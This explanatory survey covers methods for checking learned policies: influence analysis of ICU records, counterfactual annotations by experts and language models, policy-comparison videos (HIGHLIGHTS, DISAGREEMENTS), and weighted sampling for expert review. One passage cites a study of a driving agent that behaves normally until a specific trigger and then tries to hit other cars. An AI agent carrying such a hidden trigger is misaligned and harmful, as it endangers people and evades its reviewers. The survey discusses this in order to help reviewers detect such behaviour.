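The hospital test used records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, from the same Boston database used for the AI Clinician. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar steps in the records of 346 patients. The evaluation used another 346 patients, with 6,863 steps, and the method flagged six of them, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. But the policy was designed to copy common practice, and one that departed further from common practice would have fewer matching records and probably more influential ones.

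A collaborating intensive-care specialist reviewed the flagged steps using a display that showed the treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness before and after each step.

In one case, blood pressure appeared to fall sharply and nobody treated it. This step had an influence of 29%. The patient was alert, urine output was normal, and blood pressure was stable before and after. The specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. The researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, and the method no longer flagged the step.

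In another case, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but the record showed no treatment until the next step. The specialist attributed this to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, the method no longer flagged this step either.

The paper displays the other four steps but doesn't give the specialist's verdict on them. It also doesn't report how much the estimated value changed after the corrections, so it is unclear whether they would have changed anyone's opinion of the policy. It does show that one doubtful reading among thousands can noticeably affect the result, and that a specialist can recognise such a reading from a few graphs.

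### Data error, unusual patient or sound evidence?

A data error is the easiest to establish because other parts of the chart often contradict it, but the correction can still be wrong. If the untreated drop in blood pressure was real but brief, replacing it with 80 mmHg removed a true reading. The larger fault may have been in the preprocessing, which used the lowest blood pressure since the last action to represent the whole interval. A momentary dip or a loose sensor could have the same effect in any patient, so it would make more sense to change that rule for everyone than to correct one reading. Similarly, if the fluids really were late, moving them earlier made delayed treatment look prompt. Notes or pharmacy logs might show when the fluids were given.

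An unrepresentative patient has an accurate chart but differs from others in the same state in a way that the variables miss. But patients with rare outcomes also look unrepresentative. If a drug kills one patient in 20, a death after taking it is unlikely but still belongs in the estimate. Experts who remove every unlikely death will make the policy look safer than it is. They should exclude patients only for something known before the treatment, such as recent heart surgery, and apply the exclusion whether the patient survived or died. It would also help to hide the outcome, and whether the case favours the policy, until they have decided.

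A case is sound evidence if the record is accurate, the patient is typical of those the policy would treat, and no factor missing from the state explains both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Even if an expert confirms all of this for patient 1, the effective sample size remains 1.5. Reading the chart can show that the estimate relies on unsound evidence, but it can't make up for having too few patients.

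An estimate can also rest on weak evidence when no single case has much influence on it. Suppose a sixth patient had the same weight and outcome as patient 1. Removing either one would lower the estimate only from 0.89 to 0.80, but removing both would lower it to zero. In the AI Clinician's data, reviewers could similarly miss the six survivors behind the surgical patient's recommended treatment, because removing any one of them leaves the survival rate at 100%. Reviewers can guard against this by also removing cases in groups, such as all the patients who received a rarely used treatment.

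*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes a case's influence on an estimate from its influence on the policy itself. In the blood-pressure study, a faulty chart among the 346 training patients could have changed the policy's recommendations, but the method examined only the other 346 patients.

### Asking experts about treatments nobody gave

Weights and influence cannot show what would have happened to patients 4 and 5 under the policy. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) suggests asking experts to predict it. Each prediction, or *annotation*, is the expert's estimate of the outcome after an action the doctor did not take.

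Adding the annotations to the data as extra patients can bias the estimate. Suppose the data contain one mild patient, who would survive under any treatment, and one severe patient, who would die under any treatment. The true survival rate is 50%. If an expert correctly predicts that the mild patient would also have survived on another drug, adding this prediction as a third record raises the estimated rate to about 67%. Tang and Wiens avoid the problem by keeping each patient's total weight the same and dividing it between what happened and what the experts predict.

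When every alternative has an annotation and the shares are equal, their formula is simple for a policy that chooses one action in each state. It uses the patient's record until the doctor first departs from the policy, then the expert's prediction for the policy's action at that point. If the doctor never departs from the policy, it uses the actual outcome. Suppose experts give patients 4 and 5 survival chances of 90% and 70% under the policy. The estimate is then (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.7)/5 = 0.52, below the observed 0.6. The weighted estimate of 0.8 left out both patients.

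This also requires far fewer predictions. Annotating every alternative at every step would take nearly seven million predictions for the rebuilt AI Clinician. A policy with fixed choices needs at most one for each admission, at the first disagreement. Experts could still have to review many thousands of charts, and each prediction has to cover the rest of the stay, assuming the policy makes all the later decisions too. Tang and Wiens accept that such predictions may be difficult or impossible to make, and that clinicians would more naturally assume usual care after the first change.

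They tested the idea in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated stays and rewards between −1 and +1:

| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size | Correct on whether the policy beats practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 77 | 76.5% |
| Annotations added as extra trajectories | 0.128 | 207 | 50.0% |
| Shared weights, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 95.7% |
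| Shared weights, annotations assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 994 | 86.8% |
| The same, corrected with a model | 0.028 | 994 | 90.1% |

When usual care was assumed, the error was more than five times as large, but the effective sample size was the same. Once annotations are part of the data, a large effective sample size no longer means that many real outcomes support the estimate. The annotations came from the simulator, and no clinicians took part, so the study cannot show how accurate real experts would be.

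Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, show that imperfect annotations can be worse than none. They compared three ways of adding annotations to a doubly robust estimate for a single treatment decision. The best one uses annotations only to train the model that predicts outcomes:

estimate = average of [predicted outcome under the policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the actual treatment)]

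If experts are too optimistic about a treatment, the model's predictions will be too high. The second part of the formula compares those predictions with real outcomes and removes the excess on average. The other two methods also use annotations in the second part, so they lose this protection.

The protection requires accurate weights and doctors who sometimes gave the treatment that the policy recommends. If no doctor ever gave it, there are no real outcomes for correcting the experts' opinions, and this is when those opinions are most needed. If only a few patients received it, the correction is right on average but very imprecise.

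In the simulations, consistent bias did much more harm than random noise. Asking more experts averages out their individual mistakes, but it does not correct a misconception they all share about an uncommon treatment. Mandyam and colleagues also tested the methods on hospital records of potassium treatment, using 100 annotations. Their preferred method had the lowest error, but the annotations came from o1, an OpenAI language model, so this wasn't a test of clinicians either.

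*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models as annotators. Each model read a summary of the patient and predicted the blood level of potassium or sodium after a different dose, and a formula turned the prediction into a reward. Annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium when the recorded doses and the policy's doses barely overlapped, but they could help little when the policy was nearly identical to the one that produced the recorded doses.

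The benefit levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two models did no better than using the best one alone. The study suggests stopping when the data covers all the doses about equally. This criterion measures the variety of the annotations but not their accuracy, and it ignores which doses the policy would use.

These results are encouraging for treatments with a quick and predictable effect. However, the researchers could check the models' accuracy only on doses that patients had received. Predicting a blood test result a few hours ahead is also far easier than predicting whether someone with sepsis will be alive in 90 days.

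Real experts have time for far fewer than 500 annotations if each one requires reading a chart, so it matters which ones they make. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed annotation budget. The method uses each source's cost, bias and variability to choose which patients and actions to annotate and whom to ask, so that the final estimate is as accurate as possible. A hospital might use a language model to annotate routine doses and save its specialists for treatments that the policy recommends often but the records rarely contain.

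## How are disagreements ranked when both policies can be run?

In a game or a driving simulator, researchers can run both policies from the point where they disagree and compare the results, so they don't have to predict what would have happened. But two policies may have far more disagreements than anyone has time to watch, so researchers still have to choose which ones to show people.

### Finding the decisions that matter most

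The methods for doing this grew out of work on a simpler problem, which is how to summarise one policy in a short video. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that picks out the states where the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. A driver who misses a turning in a city can usually take the next one, so the Q-values are close together and the importance is low. Missing a motorway exit costs much more time, so the importance is higher.

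The program runs the policy through 50 simulations and keeps the five most important states it has found so far. It shows each one within a clip of 40 consecutive states to give the viewer context. After choosing a state, the program skips the next 50 states so that the clips don't overlap.

All five clips could still show the same kind of event. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose a summary of a Pac-Man player has room for two clips and contains a chase by ghosts with an importance of 10 and a power pellet with an importance of 5. Under the basic rule, a second chase with an importance of 9 would replace the pellet. Under the variant, the second chase is compared with the first and left out because its importance is lower, so the pellet stays.

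Amir and Amir tested both versions on Pac-Man players they had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two players and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, which would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the variant. The variant was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only when participants compared the two weakest players, which were the hardest to tell apart.

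The worst summaries showed the beginning of the game. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with these summaries. They were most misleading for the pair that should have been easiest to judge. Amir and Amir suspect that the best player took more risks early on, and so looked as if it would soon lose. Anyone who judges a policy by the first few pages of each log could make the same mistake.

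Their importance score depends on the worst available action, a weakness that would matter in medicine. If three treatments have Q-values of 10, 9 and −50, the importance is 60, even though the only real choice is between the first two. With 25 dose combinations, one will often be terrible, so nearly every state could look important. The gap between the best and second-best actions is 1 here, which seems a more sensible score. Both scores rely on the policy's own Q-values, and a badly trained policy may have similar Q-values for every action in a state that anyone would recognise as dangerous.

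### Why two good policies can look the same

Amitai and Amir (2022) explain in *I Don't Think So* why comparing two policies by making a HIGHLIGHTS video of each can fail when both are competent. The states that matter most to one policy's reward probably matter most to the other's as well, and competent policies will tend to choose the same action there. For example, two good driving policies would both assign a much higher value to braking than to not braking when a pedestrian steps into the road, so both videos would show the car stopping. The policies might follow other cars at very different distances, but this might never matter enough at any one moment to rank among the top five states.

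If the videos happen to show different situations, the viewer sees what one policy did in each situation but not what the other would have done there.

Amir and Amir had already suggested showing people the states where two policies act differently. Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, does this as follows:

1. One policy, the *leader*, controls the simulation. At every state, the program checks which action the other policy, the *disagreer*, would take.
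2. When the two actions differ, the disagreer takes over and runs by itself for h steps, while the program records where it goes.
3. The program restores the simulation to the point of disagreement. The leader continues from there until the next disagreement, when the process repeats.
4. After ten simulations, the program scores every disagreement and keeps the five highest that pass its rules on overlap.
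5. The two policies swap roles and the program starts again.

The swap is necessary because the leading policy determines which states come up. A cautious driving policy may never enter a narrow gap in fast traffic, so a comparison it leads would not show how the two policies differ in that situation. This limitation is permanent in hospital records because the clinicians always led.

### Scoring a disagreement by where it leads

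The program scores a disagreement by comparing the states that the two policies have reached h steps later. It uses both policies' Q-values, which may be on different scales, so it first converts each set to a range from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − smallest Q) / (largest Q − smallest Q)

The smallest and largest values are over all states and actions for that policy. The value of a state to one policy is its highest Q′ there, and V(s) is the sum of the two policies' values. The score is then

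importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(disagreer's last state)|

Suppose the leader reaches a state worth 0.9 by its own Q-values and 0.8 by the disagreer's, a total of 1.7. The disagreer reaches a state worth 0.4 and 0.5 by the same two measures, a total of 0.9. The disagreement's score is the difference between the totals, 0.8 out of a possible 2. Now suppose one policy overtakes a lorry on the left and the other overtakes it on the right. Both are soon clear of it, in states with totals of 1.60 and 1.58. This disagreement scores 0.02, so it is unlikely to appear in the video.

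In the first version of the paper, Amitai and Amir (2021) also described a score based only on the moment of disagreement. It adds up how much higher each policy's Q-value is for its own action than for the other's. The lorry case could score highly if each policy had a low Q-value for the other's side, even though the choice of side made almost no difference. Comparing the end states avoids this problem.

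The last-state score has weaknesses too. It leaves out what happens before the last state, so a policy that cuts in front of another car at step 2 and is safely back in lane by step 10 isn't penalized. One extreme Q-value can also compress the others into a narrow range. If a policy's Q-values range from 0 to 10 apart from a single −990, all the rest convert to between 0.99 and 1, and that policy has almost no effect on the ranking. In a random environment, one policy may end in a better state by chance. Running each branch several times and averaging the end values would reduce this effect.

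Flaws that both policies share are a more serious gap. If both ignore the same danger, they take the same action and the program records no disagreement. A developer comparing a new version of a policy with the previous one would learn what had changed, but could miss every fault carried over from the old version.

To limit repetition, the program doesn't let any two clips begin or end at the same state, or share more than a set number of states (three in the Frogger study below, five in the driving study). It also rejects a clip if the two policies are in the same state just before the end, since they have converged by then. These rules mostly remove duplicates of a single incident, so two very similar near-misses from different simulations could still take two of the five places. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might prevent this.

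### Did the videos help people?

Amitai and Amir first tested DISAGREEMENTS on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They trained an expert player that averaged 110,000 points, a mid-range player that averaged 50,000, and a player with limited vision that averaged 55,000. They recruited 74 people online and randomly assigned each person to one kind of video. Each person picked the better player in all three pairs.

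People who watched DISAGREEMENTS did better on every pair. The effect sizes, reported in the first version of the paper, were 0.488 and 0.486 for the pairs that included the expert and 0.244 for the third pair. These are rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference between the two groups' success rates when every answer is either right or wrong. The DISAGREEMENTS group was therefore right about 49 percentage points more often on the pairs with the expert and 24 points more often on the third. The p-values were below 0.0001 for the first two pairs and 0.018 for the third. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their videos and equally confident in their answers.

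One clip may explain part of this large difference. The expert's HIGHLIGHTS video showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs, and several people called the player indecisive in their comments. The video had only five clips, so one odd clip can easily outweigh the rest.

Besides choosing different clips, DISAGREEMENTS showed both players on the screen at once, in slower videos, while HIGHLIGHTS showed each player separately. The study had no group that watched randomly chosen disagreements, so it can't show whether ranking by the last-state score worked better than picking disagreements at random. It is good evidence for showing two policies acting from the same state, but weak evidence for ranking disagreements by that score.

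In the second study, 45 people watched both kinds of video, this time of cars on a busy highway. None of the driving policies was meant to be better than the others. One earned rewards for speed and for keeping clear of the car in front, another for keeping its distance from all the nearest cars, and a third for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two policies showed more of a particular trait.

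DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS when people compared the right-lane policy with the policy that kept its distance from everyone (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of this to another accident of selection, because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping car showed it in the right-hand lane. On one question comparing the right-lane policy with the clear-road policy, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, but not significantly (p = 0.187). The clips showed the clear-road car with nothing ahead of it, so it drove fast and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. Most people found the two kinds of video equally helpful.

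### When the policies have different aims

The scoring method may partly explain the mixed results on the highway. Adding the two policies' values works well when both sets of Q-values favour the same end state. But suppose a fast policy reaches a state valued at 0.9 by its own Q-values and 0.3 by a cautious policy's, while the cautious policy reaches a state valued at 0.9 by its own Q-values and 0.3 by the fast policy's. Both states total 1.2, so the disagreement scores zero, even though it clearly shows how the policies differ. A reviewer who wants to know what a policy trades away would need a different scoring rule.

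Gajcin and colleagues select almost the opposite cases. They require each policy to favour its own action clearly, and both policies to assign about the same value to the starting state (within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). The values the policies assign to their own end states must also be about equal. The fast and cautious pair would pass this last test, since each policy assigns 0.9 to the state it reaches. The program then compares the end states across all the selected disagreements and reports any features that differ significantly, such as speed or distance from the other car. This gives the reviewer a general description to check instead of a handful of clips.

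The test of how clearly a policy favours its action depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gaps between Q-values ten times as large, which can push an uncertain choice over the test's threshold without changing what the policy does. Reviewers would have to set this threshold separately for each pair of policies.

Another approach is to show where the predicted reward comes from. In *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) combined contrasting clips with reward decomposition, which splits a policy's expected reward into parts such as speed and safety. Participants understood the policies' preferences significantly better with both than with either alone. People watching the highway clips might have learned from such a breakdown that the clear-road car was driving fast because the road was empty.

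### Putting a policy where it does not normally go

Every method so far chooses from situations that one of the two policies reaches on its own. A reliable policy may follow nearly the same route every time, so ranking its usual behaviour, by any method, would not show what it does after something unexpected.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deal with this by moving the policy to a different state. They pause it at a random point and let a separate exploration policy take control for a fixed number of steps. The original policy then resumes from the new state, and people watch what it does. Many states may be impossible to reach in practice if they are simply chosen at random. The exploration policy uses only permitted moves, so everything people see could really happen, at least in the training environment.

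The researchers tested this on a simple grid with four rooms. For one task, they used a policy that usually succeeded from the room where it had trained and usually failed from an unfamiliar one. Thirty people watched clips, ten for each type of clip, and then had to identify the policy's behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos. They were right 4% of the time after random clips from the training room, 15% after clips where the policy's choice was most clear-cut, and 36% after clips from unfamiliar states.

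Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The new clips therefore stopped people from being misled, but people didn't learn much from them. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and people who had seen only successes probably picked it. In another task, participants predicted whether a policy would succeed from a given starting point. They were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time with the three types of clip, but the differences were not significant.

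These results are weak, but the clips that people would normally watch did worse than guessing on the first task. A reviewer who sees a policy only under familiar conditions may become confident about how it behaves in conditions that nobody has checked. Swapping the leader in DISAGREEMENTS reduces this risk somewhat, because it puts each policy into states that the other one reached. Researchers could also start the comparison from states chosen by an exploration policy and rank the disagreements that follow.

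*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that behaves normally until a particular event, such as being in a certain lane above another car, and then tries to hit other cars. Participants had to work out what triggered this behavior. A summary can help reviewers find such a trigger only if the event occurs in the simulations and the program selects it, which is a good reason to try unusual situations as well as ranking the usual ones.

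### What the viewer already believes

A clip also has to show its viewer something new. An intensive-care specialist would learn little from seeing a policy treat dangerously low blood pressure, however important the decision was. A 2025 paper on policy summaries in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* argues that scores based on Q-values ignore what the viewer already believes. Its method chooses demonstrations according to those beliefs, so that the viewer can work out which reward the policy is optimizing.

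It is hard to know how people learn from examples. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied summaries designed to let someone reconstruct a whole policy. Some people expect the policy to do what it did in the most similar example, while others try to infer its goal. In simulations, a summary designed for one way of reasoning worked less well for another, and in their study with human participants, how people reasoned changed with the context. A hospital might do better to first ask its reviewers what they expect the policy to do, then start with the cases where they were wrong.

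Recent work has also moved beyond video. *From Actions to Words* (2025) develops written summaries of a policy's behaviour and uses HIGHLIGHTS videos as the baseline in its user study. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that its summaries of how several robots divide up their tasks helped people answer questions about which robots would do what, and in which order. Text may suit a hospital chart better than video, but a written summary can leave out the one case a clinician would have objected to.

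### Why hospitals cannot simply do the same

DISAGREEMENTS needs two policies with Q-values and an environment that it can restore to an earlier point. A hospital doesn't have Q-values for its clinicians' decisions and can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment.

Records alone are still enough for part of the procedure. The clinician acts as the leader, the program checks what the policy would have done at each step, and the chart shows where the clinician's decisions led. To score a disagreement, however, someone must model what state the patient would have been in after h steps of the policy's treatment. Making the policy the leader requires even more modelling, because every patient state and every clinician reply would have to be simulated.

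The simulated clinician is a problem because DISAGREEMENTS requires each policy to pick a single action in each state. If the simulated clinician always chose the most common treatment, another treatment that is almost as common would look like a departure from practice. Choosing at random would add disagreements that reflect only ordinary variation among doctors.

Researchers could estimate Q-values for existing practice by calculating how patients in each state would fare under usual care. These would describe expected outcomes, which may differ from what the doctors were trying to achieve. They would probably also come from the same records and patient model as the policy's own Q-values, so the two sets could share errors. Adding the two sets, as the last-state score does, would then provide little protection against errors in either.

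Ranking by modelled end states could also send reviewers to the cases where the model is least accurate. In the rebuilt AI Clinician, a faulty transition model meant that very ill simulated patients could leave intensive care within hours and survive. Suppose the policy's branch ends this way, in a state worth the maximum of 2, while the real patient is still in intensive care in a state worth 1.2. The disagreement scores 0.8 and could go to the top of the list because of the fault. That ranking would be useful to someone checking the model, but a clinician asked to judge the treatment would be comparing the real patient's condition with an impossible recovery.

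Language-model agents in a disposable test environment are closer to the Frogger players, because evaluators can save the state of the environment, let a second agent continue from it, and see which one completes the task. These agents don't usually come with Q-values for their actions, so evaluators would have to score the results another way, perhaps by running each branch to the end several times and comparing success rates. A reviewer could then start with the disagreements that changed the success rate most, and read the logs to check that the successes were real.

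## What is lost when cases are not drawn at random?

Cases that a score ranks highest for review are not typical of the whole set. Experts who read only those cases may find many errors, but they can't tell how common errors are in the rest, and they miss any kind of error that the score doesn't pick up. If the cases were chosen partly at random, a statistical adjustment can correct for part of this loss.

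### Three ways to spend 100 reviews

An invented hospital has 10,000 recorded trajectories. The policy disagrees with the clinicians in 2,000 of them and agrees throughout in the other 8,000. (Real treatment policies often differ from the record somewhere in most trajectories, so a disagreement here would have to mean a large one.) Experts have time to review only 100 trajectories. If they could read all 10,000, they would find a serious error in the policy's advice in 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, which is 200 trajectories plus 40, or 2.4% of the pool.

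If they draw the 100 at random, they will find 2.4 errors on average. The standard error of their estimate, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, is

√[0.024 × 0.976 / 100] ≈ 1.53 percentage points

About 9% of the time they will find no errors at all.

If they draw all 100 cases from the disagreements, they will find ten errors on average. Treating this as the policy's overall error rate would give 10%, more than four times the true figure. If they know nothing about the other 8,000 trajectories, they could only conclude that the overall rate is between about 2% and 82%.

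*Stratified sampling* is a compromise. The experts decide in advance how many cases to read from each group, draw them at random within the group, and weight each group's result by its share of the pool:

overall rate = 0.2 × rate in reviewed disagreements + 0.8 × rate in reviewed agreeing cases

With n₁ disagreements and n₂ agreeing cases, the standard error is

√[0.2² × 0.1 × 0.9 / n₁ + 0.8² × 0.005 × 0.995 / n₂]

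| Disagreements / agreeing cases reviewed | Errors found on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole pool | 2.4 | 1.53 |
| 20 / 80 | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| 52 / 48 | 5.4 | 1.16 |
| 70 / 30 | 7.2 | 1.26 |
| 90 / 10 | 9.1 | 1.89 |
| 100 / 0 | 10 | no estimate possible |

The 52/48 split gives the smallest standard error. It follows *Neyman allocation*, which assigns reviews to each group in proportion to its share of the pool multiplied by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's error rate. Here the two products are 0.060 and 0.056, so the small group with many errors gets slightly more than half of the reviews. The estimate is as precise as one from 173 random cases. Moving to 70/30 finds nearly two more errors and loses little precision, but if more than 83 of the reviews go to disagreements, the estimate becomes less precise than a random sample's.

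The best split depends on error rates that nobody knows yet. If disagreement had nothing to do with error, and both groups had an error rate of 2.4%, the 70/30 split would have a standard error of 2.27 points, much worse than random sampling. Reading a few cases from each group first would give the experts some idea of whether the error rates differ.

The standard error also doesn't show how lopsided the estimates are. Under the 70/30 plan, the 30 agreeing cases contain no errors 86% of the time. If the experts also find seven errors among the 70 disagreements, the estimate is 2.0%. A single error among the 30 would raise it to 4.7%. The estimates are right on average, but any one of them is likely to be a little too low or much too high.

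### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

A more general method gives the same answer here and also works when every case has a different chance of selection. The *inclusion probability* of a case is the known chance that the sampling plan picks it for review. Under the 70/30 plan it is 3.5% for a disagreement (70 out of 2,000) and 0.375% for an agreeing case (30 out of 8,000). *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each result by this chance:

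estimated error rate = (1 / N) × Σ yᵢ / cᵢ

N is the number of cases in the pool, the sum is over the reviewed cases, yᵢ is 1 if case i contains an error and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its inclusion probability. Each error found among the disagreements counts as about 29 errors in the pool, and each one found among the agreeing cases counts as about 267. The estimate is right on average because a case with a 1-in-267 chance of being reviewed counts 267 times when it is reviewed. The importance weights used in off-policy evaluation work the same way, but they depend on an estimate of how clinicians behave, whereas a hospital that designs its own sample knows the probabilities exactly.

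Correcting for non-random sampling can change an estimate substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Scripts came with 11.5% of the add-ons, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample so that they would see more flaws in code. In the raw sample, 38.7% of the add-ons were vulnerable, and weighting lowered this to 27.3%.

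Large weights also magnify mistakes. In the invented hospital, a reviewer who wrongly marks one correct agreeing case as an error adds 2.7 points to the estimate, which is more than the true error rate. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) similarly warns that small inclusion probabilities make corrections unstable.

Pinterest has to manage both problems every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. In its usual settings, a post's chance of selection is proportional to

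views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from an existing safety model, and ε is a small positive number that gives even the safest-looking posts a chance of being selected. A language model then labels the selected posts. Because violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed violations do. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports will be false. When the estimate jumps, Pinterest therefore sends the violations that contribute most to it to human specialists. A hospital could similarly ask a second expert to check any errors found among the agreeing cases. The second expert should also check some of the cases that the first expert passed, since checking only the errors would push the estimate down.

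None of this works if the probability of selecting each case is unknown. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that people usually review an AI system's conversations because of a complaint, a flag or something that caught a reviewer's attention. To test the effect, they took conversations in which users had rated every response, drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others, and analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

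The same thing would happen in the invented hospital if staff referred disagreements to the experts at twice the rate of other cases and nobody corrected for it. The experts would find errors in 3.7% of the cases on average. After 1,000 reviews, their 95% interval would run from about 2.5% to 4.8%, which excludes the true rate of 2.4%. More reviews would only narrow the interval around 3.7%. *Don't Match the Noise* lists as an open question how to estimate inclusion probabilities for cases that experts picked themselves.

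### Why nobody can correct a fixed list

The most common way to use a ranking is to read the top 100 cases. Those cases have an inclusion probability of 1 and all the others have 0, so dividing by the inclusion probability cannot correct for the cases left out.

If experts review only the top 100 cases, no formula based on their reviews can give the right error rate on average for every pool. Two pools of 10,000 cases could have the same top 100, with the policy right in all of the other 9,900 cases in the first pool and wrong in all of them in the second. The experts would read the same charts either way, so any formula would give the same answer for both pools, although their true error rates differ by 99 percentage points.

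An alternative is to use a model to predict the unread cases, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of the model. Kawano and colleagues cite tests of this approach on language-model benchmarks, where the predictions come from the scores of earlier models. No method consistently beat the simple average of a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones. A learned policy that departs from existing practice poses a similar problem, because the predictor is trained on past cases that someone else decided.

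Adding a few random cases allows an unbiased but rough estimate. If the experts read the top 90 cases and ten drawn at random from the rest, the standard error is nearly five points.

### Letting predictions guide the sample

Sorting cases into two groups ignores a lot of information. Statisticians have developed methods that give each case its own chance of selection, based on a prediction of how likely it is to contain an error.

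Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, worked out the best chances for estimating a classifier's error rate. In their method, the chance of drawing a case is proportional to

√[(1 − 2R) × e + R²]

where e is the classifier's own estimate of its chance of being wrong on that case, and R is the average of those estimates over the pool. If these estimates matched the true rates in the invented hospital, each disagreement would be 4.2 times as likely to come up as an agreeing case. About 51 of the 100 reviews would then go to disagreements, almost the same as under Neyman allocation.

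Sawade and colleagues tested the method on a spam filter trained on old emails and applied to newer ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. Labelling 70 emails chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as labelling 200 random ones. But random sampling gave better estimates for a naive Bayes classifier, which often gave wrong answers with near-certain probabilities. The method hardly ever picked those confident mistakes, and gave them enormous weights when it did.

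Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, address this by having a second model, the *surrogate*, predict where the first one goes wrong. Their method chooses one case at a time and can retrain the surrogate after each label. The chances of selection therefore change as the review goes on, and the m-th reviewed case gets the weight

1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

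where N is the size of the pool, M is the budget, and q is the chance that the case had of being picked at that step. If every remaining case is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1), all the weights equal 1, and the estimate is the ordinary average. In the invented hospital, if disagreements have a 52% chance of supplying the first case, a disagreement gets a weight of 0.39 and an agreeing case gets 1.66.

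On image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the simpler datasets, and about half as many for the hardest. Without the weights, their estimates clearly overstated the error. The results also depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. In one test with little training data, choosing images by the classifier's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling, while a random forest, a simpler type of model, was the best surrogate. Its mistakes differed from the classifier's, so it could help find some of the images the classifier got wrong. This is a reason not to rank a policy's decisions by its own Q-values alone.

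Predictions can also go directly into the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with the average prediction for the whole pool, then correct it using the reviewed cases:

estimate = average over all cases of [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × dᵢ / cᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the predicted result for case i, and dᵢ is 1 if somebody reviewed it and 0 if not. Suppose a language model reads all 10,000 trajectories and its predictions average 4%. If experts read a random 100 and find that the model's predictions are 1.5 points too high on average, the estimate is 2.5%. The best plan is to make each case's chance of review proportional to the expected size of the model's mistake, so that experts focus on the cases where the model is least reliable.

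Zrnic and Candès tested this on surveys and protein data. To estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, their method needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without predictions, and about 25% fewer than a random sample with predictions. Where the plain random sample needed 100 answers, the random sample with predictions needed about 20 and the targeted one about 15, so most of the reduction came from the predictions. The choice of cases mattered more in an analysis of age and income, where it reduced the number of answers needed by over 60% compared with random sampling that used predictions.

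These savings depend on knowing where the predictions are bad. When Zrnic and Candès trained the prediction model on only ten examples and never updated it, targeted sampling did worse than random. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor uncertainty scores can produce overly noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this by learning a smooth sampling rule that aims for the most precise estimate, rather than trusting the uncertainty scores as they are. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, used eight datasets to test a method that keeps updating its predictions. It beat an earlier method of the same kind in most settings, but comparison with simpler methods, including random sampling, showed that the extra adaptation sometimes hurts.

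The simplest protection, which Zrnic and Candès use, is to mix the targeted plan with a random one. If half of the hospital's reviews come from the disagreements and half from the whole pool, about 60 will be disagreements and 40 agreeing cases. Treated as a fixed 60/40 split, this plan has a standard error of 1.18 points, close to the best possible. If disagreement turns out to be unrelated to error, the standard error is 1.98 points, which is worse than random sampling but better than the 2.27 of the 70/30 plan.

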